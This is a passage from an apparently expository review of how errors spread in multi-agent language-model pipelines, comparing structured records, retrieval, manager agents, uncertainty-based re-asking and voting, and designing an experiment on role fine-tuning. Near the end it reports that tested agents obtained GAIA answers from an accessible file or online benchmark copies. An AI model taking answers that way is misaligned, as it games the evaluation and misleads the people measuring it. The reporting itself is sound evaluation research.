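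The structured version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons and less accurate in five. The average gain was 17.3 percentage points on PythonIO, 4.4 on AGIEval and 1.6 on LogiQA. Much of the gain appeared before the first handoff, although Barrak concludes that structured handoffs prevent cascades. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for pipelines that used the same model for all three agents. The column for the first agent averages over every structured pipeline in which the model was the planner.

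| Questions and model | Model alone | Simple pipeline | First agent of a structured pipeline | Structured pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO, Claude | 53.5 | 61.4 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
| PythonIO, GPT-4o | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| AGIEval, Claude | 58.2 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| AGIEval, GPT-4o | 43.7 | 57.4 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| LogiQA, Claude | 79.5 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| LogiQA, GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

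On PythonIO, Claude scored 53.5% alone and 96.1% as the first agent, even though it had no input from other agents. The structured version probably gave the models more room to reason. GPT-4o alone took a median of 0.7 seconds per question, which suggests that it picked a letter without working through the problem. This part of the gain is a lower origination rate (e), which a better prompt for a single model might also achieve.

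The record also helped later agents keep correct answers. In the simple pipelines on PythonIO, the final accuracy depended almost entirely on the last model. Two pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o scored 71.7%, close to GPT-4o's score alone, although Gemini alone scored 99.2%. With the record, they scored 99.2% and 98.4%. GPT-4o reached only 89.0% as a first agent, so it must have kept correct answers from Gemini that it would not have found itself.

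An agent that keeps what it receives may also keep the errors in it. A chain of three GPT-4o copies scored 89.0% on PythonIO, no better than GPT-4o's average as a first agent. But on AGIEval the later copies raised accuracy from about 60% to 77%, so they repaired errors there.

Barrak reports that Claude, as executor, repaired a wrong answer in 10.0% of cases, compared with 2.3% for GPT-4o and 1.3% for Gemini. These percentages match the number of repairs as a share of all the AGIEval questions, including those the planner had already got right, so they understate the recovery rate (r). If each planner erred equally often in all its pipelines, r was about 49% for Claude, 14% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-4o. All three changed less than 2% of the right answers they received to wrong ones. Claude's lead may be partly due to its place in the pipelines, because most of the errors it received came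 from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and may have been easier to repair.

Barrak gives these rates only for the structured version, so they don't show whether the record raised r. The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Gemini alone scored within about a point of the best pipeline on every set of questions.

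### Better evidence and better organisation

A developer can also give the agents more evidence, or reorganise them by assigning roles, adding agents or appointing a supervisor. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in debates of three, five or seven agents. The agents first answered a question independently, then read one another's answers and revised their own for up to four more rounds. To isolate the effect of each change, Pitre and colleagues compared debates that used the same questions and differed only in that change.

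Giving the agents retrieved evidence reduced failures by far the most. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts, it cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, a reduction of 38.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 32.7 to 43.8). Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and assigning them explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but the debates still failed about as often.

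The accuracy figures for the same two sets seem to contradict the finding on roles.

| Version of the debate | HotpotQA, average accuracy | MuSiQue, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 35.5% | 15.3% |
| Roles | 72.3% | 40.5% |
| Retrieval | 76.3% | 51.0% |

Debates with roles did far better than debates with only the question, but the roles included an evidence reader and a retriever, so the agents with roles probably had evidence as well. They did somewhat worse than agents with retrieval and no roles. Other question sets allow a cleaner comparison. On financial questions, where both versions had a calculator, average accuracy was 48.7% without roles and 46.7% with them. On ethical questions, it was 61.5% with or without roles.

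These agents got their roles only from prompts, so the result doesn't show that trained roles would fail. Telling a model that it is a sceptic gives it no new information, but fine-tuning might train it to recognise particular mistakes. The debates also differ from a pipeline because every agent received the question and tried to answer it before reading the other agents' work.

If we treat a whole debate as one step, we can calculate its recovery and origination rates from the paper's counts. The final answer was right in about 34% of cases where most agents were wrong after the first round, and wrong in about 9% of cases where most were right. The recovery rate varied from 11% on ethical questions to 61% on medical ones, but hardly changed with the number of agents. Pitre and colleagues don't split these counts by whether the agents had retrieval. Retrieval probably lowered e, because the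 first answers were supported by evidence, and raised r, because agents could check one another's claims.

Pitre and colleagues also argue that recovery from errors distinguishes successful debates from failed ones. Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. Agents held on to a wrong interpretation in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Some of this contrast is to be expected, because a group that overcomes its errors usually ends up with the right answer. The labelling also differed, because the model that labelled the failed debates knew they had failed.

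In the contract example, giving the analyst clause 2 would change the pipeline without changing the models, though this would lengthen its input. A new title for the analyst would not reveal that the start date is wrong.

### A manager that checks the work

In a centralised team, a manager assigns the work and reads the results before combining them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this arrangement with single agents and three other kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts and a matched limit on total work. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations.

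The most useful contrast is with independent teams, whose agents work in parallel without reading one another's output. A final step joins their results without checking them. The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers can't be multiples of the single-agent failure rate, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be over 900%.

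The two figures instead estimate how much extra work failures of coordination cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Kim and colleagues define a second measure that does compare failure rates:

A = (failure rate of the team) / (failure rate of a single agent)

By this measure, amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On four of the benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times as often as single agents. The scores for centralised teams on the same benchmarks imply a failure rate of 53.7%, almost the same as for single agents.

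A manager therefore seems to undo the harm of splitting the work, without making the team more reliable than one agent. This comparison can't isolate the effect of checking, because the manager also divides the task and can send agents back for further rounds. It also doesn't measure cascades between agents, because independent agents never read one another's work. The amplification factor was not significantly related to success once the paper's statistical model included other features of the teams (p = 0.66).

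The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Independent teams reached about 55%, so roughly 70% of the gain came without any checking. On PlanCraft, where agents plan how to make objects in the game Minecraft, centralised teams cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. The manager assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, but only the crafting agent's job was necessary.

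This matters for pipelines because their steps usually depend on one another, as they do in PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to reduce success when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

Centralised teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, while independent teams used about 1.6 times as many. Routing everything through a manager cuts the direct paths between workers, but it also makes the manager's errors more dangerous, as in the star systems where a false notice given to the manager reached every agent.

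### Asking again when answers disagree

A manager could save work by questioning only doubtful answers if it could identify them, but an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, average confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93% when the final answer was right, and by 10.5 points to 89% when it was wrong.

Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, measure whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. In their system, HASSUM, a manager passes questions to workers, most of them small models. After each answer, the software samples four more from the same worker, groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy:

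H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all five answers mean the same thing, H is zero, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. A second measure, semantic density, is higher when the answers are closer in meaning on average. The manager accepts an answer if the entropy is at most 1.1 and the density at least 0.8. Otherwise it usually rephrases the question, tries another worker or consults several at once.

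The entropy limit is loose. If two of the five answers share one meaning, two share another and the fifth has a third, the entropy is 1.055, and the answer passes even though no meaning has a majority. The paper reports the same median entropy for its small workers, so such splits may have been common.

Knowlton and colleagues compared the system with and without the two measures. The table gives the percentage of right answers on six of their nine benchmarks.

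| Questions | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19 | 41 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 70 | 78 |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 73 | 74 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96 | 93 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 55 | 45 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 68 | 54 |

On TruthfulQA and StrategyQA, asking again often turned a vague or unstable answer into a right one, which raises r. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it fixed few errors and changed many right answers to wrong ones, which raises e. Pitre and colleagues got their large gains from retrieval on these same two sets. When an agent lacks evidence, supplying it works better than asking again.

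The method can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. In one test, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. When the manager used only entropy, it accepted the mistake because the answers varied so little. When it used only density, it asked again but accepted the second answer, which still relied on the wrong founder.

Errors also look more certain after a handoff. The analyst in the contract example would calculate 31 July 2027 from the wrong start date every time, so its entropy would be zero. Only the extractor could have shown any uncertainty, and only if it sometimes copied a different date. A developer who uses this method therefore needs to apply it where facts first enter the pipeline.

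Knowlton and colleagues ran most versions only once. The method may be fragile, because on StrategyQA, using either measure alone gave lower accuracy than using neither. Stronger models also trigger the method less often. When GPT-5.4 replaced both the manager and the workers, average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, but the system's accuracy was about the same, so its remaining errors were probably ones it made consistently. The method requires four extra samples for every worker's answer, plus any retries.

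### Repetition and voting

Systems can also take a vote among repeated answers. *The Six Sigma Agent*, from the company Lyzr, splits a job into small steps and runs each step five times on inexpensive models. The system groups answers with similar meanings, and a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system adds four answers at a time, up to a total of 13.

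If each answer is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that most of n answers are wrong is

P = Σₖ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k larger than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With five answers that are each wrong 5% of the time, P is only 0.12%. The paper claims that up to 13 answers reduce errors to 3.4 per million, the target of the Six Sigma quality standard in manufacturing. That would be 14,700 times better than a single answer.

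The paper describes this as a result from three business uses, but its appendix shows that the error rates were calculated from the formula rather than measured. They also don't quite match the formula, which gives about 1 error per million for 13 answers with p = 0.05.

The system also rarely collects 13 answers, because it stops at five when the vote is clear. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least four of the five would be wrong in about 30 votes per million. If those wrong answers agreed, the system would accept them without collecting more, so it would miss its target even with independent errors. The paper reports that about 11% of votes were close, but at the same 5% rate, two or more of the five answers would be wrong in only 2.3% of votes. The models must have erred or disagreed more often than the calculation assumes.

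Correlated errors do much more damage. The paper gives its own formula for them:

P′ = (1 − c)P + c × p

where c is the correlation between the models' errors. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, P′ is then about 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. To reach the target, the correlation would have to stay below about 0.00005. At 0.21, the average among the small open judges discussed earlier, the rate would be about 10,500 per million.

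Voting could still be worthwhile, since even 4,000 errors per million is 0.4%, well below 5%. Voting mainly lowers e, by removing mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. It can't remove an error in the input that all the voters share, so 13 analysts with the same wrong form would agree on the same wrong deadline. The paper puts the extra waiting time for five parallel answers at 47%. It also claims that voting among small models costs 80% less than using an expensive reasoning model, but a pipeline that already uses small models would pay for at least five calls per step instead of one.

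### Mechanisms and costs compared

| Change | Main effect on errors | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured record | Lowers e, partly before any handoff | Average gains of 1.6 to 17.3 points on three sets of questions | Two to three times a single model |
| Retrieval | Probably lowers e and raises r | Failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% in debates | Searches and longer inputs |
| Manager | Cuts paths between workers and adds a check | Fewer failures than independent teams, but about as many as single agents | Nearly four times the tokens of a single agent |
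| Asking again when uncertain | Raises r for unstable answers, but can raise e | From 14 points worse to 22 points better on the question sets above | Four extra samples per answer, plus retries |
| Voting | Lowers e for errors that vary between attempts | Calculation, with no measured error rate | Five to 13 calls per step |

Of these changes, retrieval has the best evidence and is the only one that gives downstream agents information they lacked. Central checking could also add information if the manager had the source documents. Voting and asking again use only the information the agents already have, so they suit errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

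All these changes could be combined with role training, and researchers have tried some combinations. Park and colleagues trained a searcher and a generator that worked with retrieved documents, and Zeng and colleagues trained teams with an orchestrator. Both groups kept these features throughout, so their results don't show how much retrieval or the orchestrator contributed.

Motwani and colleagues came closest to a full comparison by testing trained and untrained pipelines with and without voting. Training improved their Llama pipeline only when combined with voting.

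None of the trials of structured records or uncertainty measures described here used agents trained for their roles. Structured records should work well with supervised fine-tuning, because the training examples can use the same format and include fields for sources and doubts. Uncertainty measures might work badly with it, because if fine-tuning makes an agent's answers more uniform, its remaining errors will vary less between samples and the manager will have less reason to question them.

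## What experiment would show that fine-tuned agents make the whole system fail less

Role training, retrieval and checks at handoffs have each lowered failure rates in at least one trial, but none of the studies described so far compared all three in one pipeline at the same cost. Such a comparison could test whether, on tasks unlike the training tasks, a pipeline with separately tuned roles fails less often as a whole than the best alternative of equal cost, and whether this is because its agents introduce fewer errors or repair more of them.

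The contract pipeline would make a good test. Researchers could train its agents on supply contracts and test them on leases and insurance policies, where the answer is still a date that a program can check. At least one downstream agent would need access to the contract so that the pipeline could correct a wrong start date.

### Four rivals

The separately tuned pipeline has to beat four alternatives, because each one represents a different explanation for its success.

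| Alternative | Explanation that a win over it rules out |
|---|---|
| The base model with a good prompt for each role | Prompts alone would have done as well |
| One model tuned on the examples of all roles, used in every role | The gain comes from the extra examples, not from separate weights |
| One model trained alone on the whole task, placed in every role | The gain comes from general skill at the task, not from learning a role |
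| The same model working as a single agent | The job never needed a pipeline |

A fair comparison between separate adapters and one shared adapter trained on pooled examples needs the same total data and number of trained weights on both sides. If each of the four roles has 5,000 examples, the shared adapter has to train on all 20,000. Four adapters of rank 16 hold four times as many trained weights as one, so the shared adapter needs a rank of 64. The model for each role should first be trained on the whole task, as in Shen and colleagues' best version, and that stage counts towards the separate adapters' training budget.

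The single agent gets as many tokens per task as the whole pipeline, and can use them to write one longer answer or to write several and take a vote. This baseline is hard to beat. On mathematics, every voting pipeline in the main comparison by Zeng and colleagues scored below a simple vote over three answers from their model trained alone.

A comparison at equal cost also has to include training. If training costs $2,000 and the pipeline will handle 10,000 contracts before the developer replaces it, training adds 20 cents per contract. The budget for the untrained pipeline can therefore include another 20 cents per contract for retrieval, extra checks or repeated answers.

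Each of the five systems then runs with and without checks at the handoffs, which makes ten conditions. The checker can read the contract but not the answer key. The single agent has no handoffs, so the checker reads its draft instead. Both versions are needed because checks and training may remove the same errors. For example, training might cut the failure rate from 20% to 15% without checks, but only from 14% to 13% with them. A developer who already had the checks would then gain little from training.

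### Measuring where the errors go

To find out why a pipeline improved, researchers can test each agent separately. They give it correct inputs and count how often it introduces an error (e), then give it faulty inputs and count how often it removes the error (r).

Researchers need to test every version of an agent on the same fixed set of faulty inputs, some with planted errors and some with real mistakes from untrained agents. If they use only the errors that each pipeline makes by itself, the recovery rate r can fall even when the downstream agent hasn't changed. Suppose an untrained extractor makes easy errors on 5% of contracts and hard ones on another 5%, and the analyst repairs half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones. The analyst's recovery rate is 30%. If training cuts the extractor's easy errors to 1%, the same analyst repairs only about 17% of the errors it receives,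 because more of them are hard ones.

Given e and r for each agent, the two-rate model predicts how often the whole pipeline should fail. The researchers can then change one rate at a time to see which one produces a gain. For example, training four identical agents might lower e from 0.10 to 0.07 and raise r from 0.30 to 0.35.

| Rates used in the model | Predicted failure rate of four agents |
|---|---|
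| Both rates before training | 21.8% |
| Only e changes | 15.9% |
| Only r changes | 20.2% |
| Both rates change | 14.8% |

Most of the predicted gain here comes from preventing errors. If the trained pipeline actually failed on 20% of tasks, the single-agent tests would be leaving out something that happens in the pipeline. The agents might make their errors on the same difficult contracts, much as Singh and Pawar's handoff checks missed the same errors. Or the errors that reach a real reviewer might be harder to catch than those in the fixed set.

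The researchers also need to report wrong answers given without a warning separately, because these can be mistaken for correct ones. For example, one pipeline might give a wrong deadline for 5% of contracts and refuse to answer for another 15%, while a second gives a wrong deadline for 15% and never refuses. If refusals count as failures, the second pipeline fails less often, but it gives managers three times as many wrong deadlines. The main comparison should still count refusals as failures, since otherwise a pipeline could score well by answering only easy questions.

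A reviewer can look better than it is because e and r don't capture all of its false alarms. Suppose a reviewer objects to 60% of faulty memos and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 memos are faulty, it raises 60 justified objections and 90 false ones. Some false alarms turn correct work into wrong work, which counts toward e. Others only waste a person's time, which neither e nor r measures.

### Swapping agents after training

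To test whether the benefit of training one agent depends on training the others, researchers can put one trained agent at a time into the untrained pipeline, then put one untrained agent at a time into the fully trained pipeline. With four roles, that takes eight mixed pipelines. Suppose a trained extractor lowers the failure rate by 2 points when the other agents are untrained, but replacing it with the untrained version in the fully trained pipeline raises the rate by 6 points. Then most of its benefit in the trained pipeline depends on the other agents being trained too.

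Zeng and colleagues used a version of this method to explain why their generator-and-evaluator loop succeeded. They first gave the model trained alone the same chances to retry, then replaced that model with the loop's generator, then added the loop's evaluator. This showed how much of the gain came from retrying and how much came from each trained agent.

Another test changes an upstream model after training, as happens in practice when a company retires a model or a better one appears. The researchers replace the extractor's base model in both the separately tuned pipeline and the prompted one, leave the other agents alone, and measure the failure rates again. Suppose the prompted pipeline's failure rate rises from 20% to 21%, while the tuned pipeline's rises from 15% to 23%. The tuned agents would then have adapted to a particular extractor, and the developer would have to retrain them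 whenever it changed. It is worth trying a stronger extractor as well as a weaker one, because even a better model may write in a form that the trained analyst hasn't seen.

### How many tasks

Suppose the best alternative fails on 20% of tasks and the researchers want to detect a fall to 15%. They usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each pipeline gets its own set of tasks, the number needed per pipeline is about

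n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. With 0.20 and 0.15, this gives about 900 tasks per pipeline.

Giving both pipelines the same tasks is more efficient, because only the tasks on which their results differ can favour one of them. Let b be the share of tasks that the trained pipeline fixes, and c the share that it breaks. Then

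n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If the trained pipeline fixes 12% of tasks and breaks 7%, the failure rate still falls by 5 points, and the experiment needs only about 600 tasks. This smaller number depends on how much the two pipelines fail on the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, the trained pipeline would fix 17% and break 12%, and the same-task design would again need about 900 tasks. Researchers can compare the counts of fixed and broken tasks with McNemar's test, as Zeng and colleagues did for many of their comparisons.

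These numbers apply to one comparison, but the claim requires all four to succeed. If each comparison has an 80% chance of success and the four are independent, the chance that all four succeed is only 41%. If the true gain over each rival is 5 points, using about 1,000 shared tasks raises the chance of success to 95% for each comparison and 81% for all four. Detecting a gain half that size would take four times as many tasks.

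Tests of single agents need separate samples. Detecting a rise in r from 30% to 40% takes about 350 faulty inputs for each version of an agent, and detecting a fall in e from 10% to 7% takes about 1,350 correct ones. Using the same inputs for both versions would usually reduce these numbers.

### Why more tasks can't replace more training runs

Testing on a thousand tasks can show that one trained pipeline is better than another, but it doesn't establish that the training method works, because the same method can produce a better or worse pipeline with a different random seed. The seed affects the parts of training left to chance, such as the order of the examples.

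Suppose the gain from tuning each agent separately varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. After one run, the average gain is uncertain by about 6 points either way, even with unlimited test tasks, so a measured gain of 5 points could be luck. With five runs of each method, the uncertainty falls to about 3.7 points, not counting the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

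The main obstacle is computing time. Zeng and colleagues trained each pipeline once, and their runs took about 235 days in total on single machines, most of them using two graphics processors. Running everything five times would take nearly 1,200 days. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters takes much less computing time, so it would be sensible to start there.

Before they see the test results, researchers also need to choose which saved version of each trained pipeline to use. Otherwise the method with more saved versions has more chances to score well by luck.

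### Rising accuracy and slower gains in reliability

The same trained pipeline can succeed on a task in one run and fail on it in the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) studied this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service requests from τ-bench.

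They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was. Their reliability score averages three things: how consistently an agent behaves, how well it copes with such changes, and how well its confidence matches its results. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome is

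(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

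The size of this gap depends partly on the scale, because even the weakest agent scored 0.69 for reliability, which left less room to improve. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three quarters and the distance from perfect reliability by about half. Consistent failure also raises the score, so the agent with 16.7% accuracy gets 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while one with 50.3% accuracy gets 0.55.

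The finding still matters for fine-tuned pipelines, because two pipelines that both fail on 20% of tasks can need different remedies. If one always fails on insurance policies, the developer can send those to a person. If the other fails unpredictably on a fifth of its attempts at any contract, a vote over several runs would help. Researchers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times. But running 600 tasks five times provides less evidence than running 3,000 different tasks, because the repeated runs add no new contracts.

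Two of the study's methods would also make the comparison fairer. One is to test several wordings of the instructions. Accuracy often fell when the researchers reworded them, so a single badly worded prompt could make fine-tuning look better than it is. The other is to choose the metrics before running the experiments, so that the researchers' expectations can't influence the choice. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they did this.

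The group also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file in a folder they had access to or from copies of the benchmark online, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. A pipeline with web access could similarly find old contracts and their deadlines, so the test needs unpublished documents.

The study tested single agents without role training, so it can't show whether specialists are more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is mildly encouraging for pipelines of small specialists. Rabanser and colleagues leave open how errors spread between agents and when interaction amplifies or dampens them.

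### When a model marks the answers

A program can mark a date, but a memo also contains advice and explanations. Researchers often ask a language model to judge such text, and its mistakes distort the failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out the arithmetic in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge accepts a right output and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If the true failure rate is f, the judge will on average report

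g = f × q₀ + (1 − f)(1 − q₁)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the values in one of their illustrations, a true fall from 20% to 15% looks like a fall from 22% to 19%. The separate-task design would then need about 2,800 tasks per pipeline to detect it, instead of 900. If people label a sample of outputs, the researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve for the true rate:

f = (g + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

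This correction works only if the judge is equally accurate on both pipelines, and fine-tuning could easily change that. A writer trained on polished memos may produce wrong memos that look more like right ones. In the table, training raises the true failure rate by 2 points and makes errors harder for the judge to spot, while q₁ stays at 0.9.

| Pipeline | True failure rate | Wrong outputs the judge rejects | Failure rate the judge reports | Rate after correction with the untrained pipeline's q₀ and q₁ |
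|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 70% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Trained | 22% | 50% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The judge ranks the trained pipeline higher even though it is worse, and the correction makes the false gain larger. Fiedler (2026) warns of this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and gives an example with real exam questions where the comparison was reversed. The remedy is to estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each pipeline, from outputs that people label without knowing which pipeline wrote them.

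A judge's accuracy can also vary within one pipeline. The judge in Singh and Pawar's experiment flagged fewer altered figures in the later agents' text, so researchers who use a judge to measure e and r need labelled samples from every role. But *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat a judge's verdicts as true or apply rough corrections.

A weak judge may not even save labour. Suppose the true failure rate is 20%, and people label 560 outputs, half right and half wrong, to estimate q₀ and q₁. With the values above, the corrected failure rate has a 95% confidence interval about 10 points wide, however many more outputs the judge marks. If people instead labelled 560 random outputs and the researchers used no judge, the interval would be only 6.6 points wide. A judge that was right 95% of the time on both right and wrong outputs would give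 an interval about 4.7 points wide with the same number of labels. It is therefore better to choose tasks that a program can mark, and to use a judge only for the parts of the output that the program can't check.

### What each result would mean

The table lists possible results for the separately tuned pipeline. Several of them could occur together.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It beats all four rivals on new tasks, e is lower and r is unchanged | Training prevents errors, but the errors that remain spread as easily as before |
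| It beats all four rivals on new tasks and r is higher | Training also makes agents better at stopping cascades |
| It beats the prompted model but ties with the model tuned on pooled examples | The examples help, and one shared adapter is enough |
| It ties with or loses to the model trained alone and placed in every role | General skill at the task is enough, and role training adds nothing |
| It ties with or loses to the single agent | The developer can drop the pipeline |
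| Its lead disappears when both pipelines have checks | Checks remove the same errors, so the cheaper method is preferable |
| e falls, but r falls too and the whole pipeline is no better | The agents do their own work better but trust their inputs too much |
| It wins only on the kind of contract it trained on | Training taught familiar patterns that don't carry over to new documents |
| It wins until an upstream model changes | The gain is real but needs retraining at every change |
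| It fails less often but gives more wrong answers without warning | The pipeline may be more dangerous, depending on the cost of an undetected error |

A small measured difference doesn't show that the pipelines are equal. If the measured gain is 1 point with an interval from −3 to +5, a useful gain of 5 points is still possible. To claim a tie, the researchers need to decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

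### Parts that researchers have already tried

| Part of the experiment | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One model tuned on pooled examples | Shen and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | Counts of how errors spread |
| One model trained alone, placed in every role | Zeng and colleagues | Several seeds, equal compute and test tasks from a different source |
| A single agent with a larger budget | Zeng and colleagues | Exactly equal numbers of tokens |
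| Checks at handoffs on and off | Singh and Pawar | Trained agents, and checks without the answers |
| Planted errors | Singh and Pawar; Xie and colleagues; Gong and colleagues | Agents trained for their roles |
| Failure rate predicted from e and r | Yang and colleagues, for one model revising its own answers | A pipeline with different roles |
| One trained agent replaced by its untrained version | Motwani and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues | Larger samples and several seeds |
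| An upstream model changed after training | None of the studies discussed here | The whole test |

The easiest part still to be done is planting errors in already trained pipelines, such as those of Zeng and colleagues, because it needs no new training. Researchers could replace the generator's first attempt with a complete but wrong answer, then count how often the trained and untrained evaluators reject it and how often the loop then corrects it.
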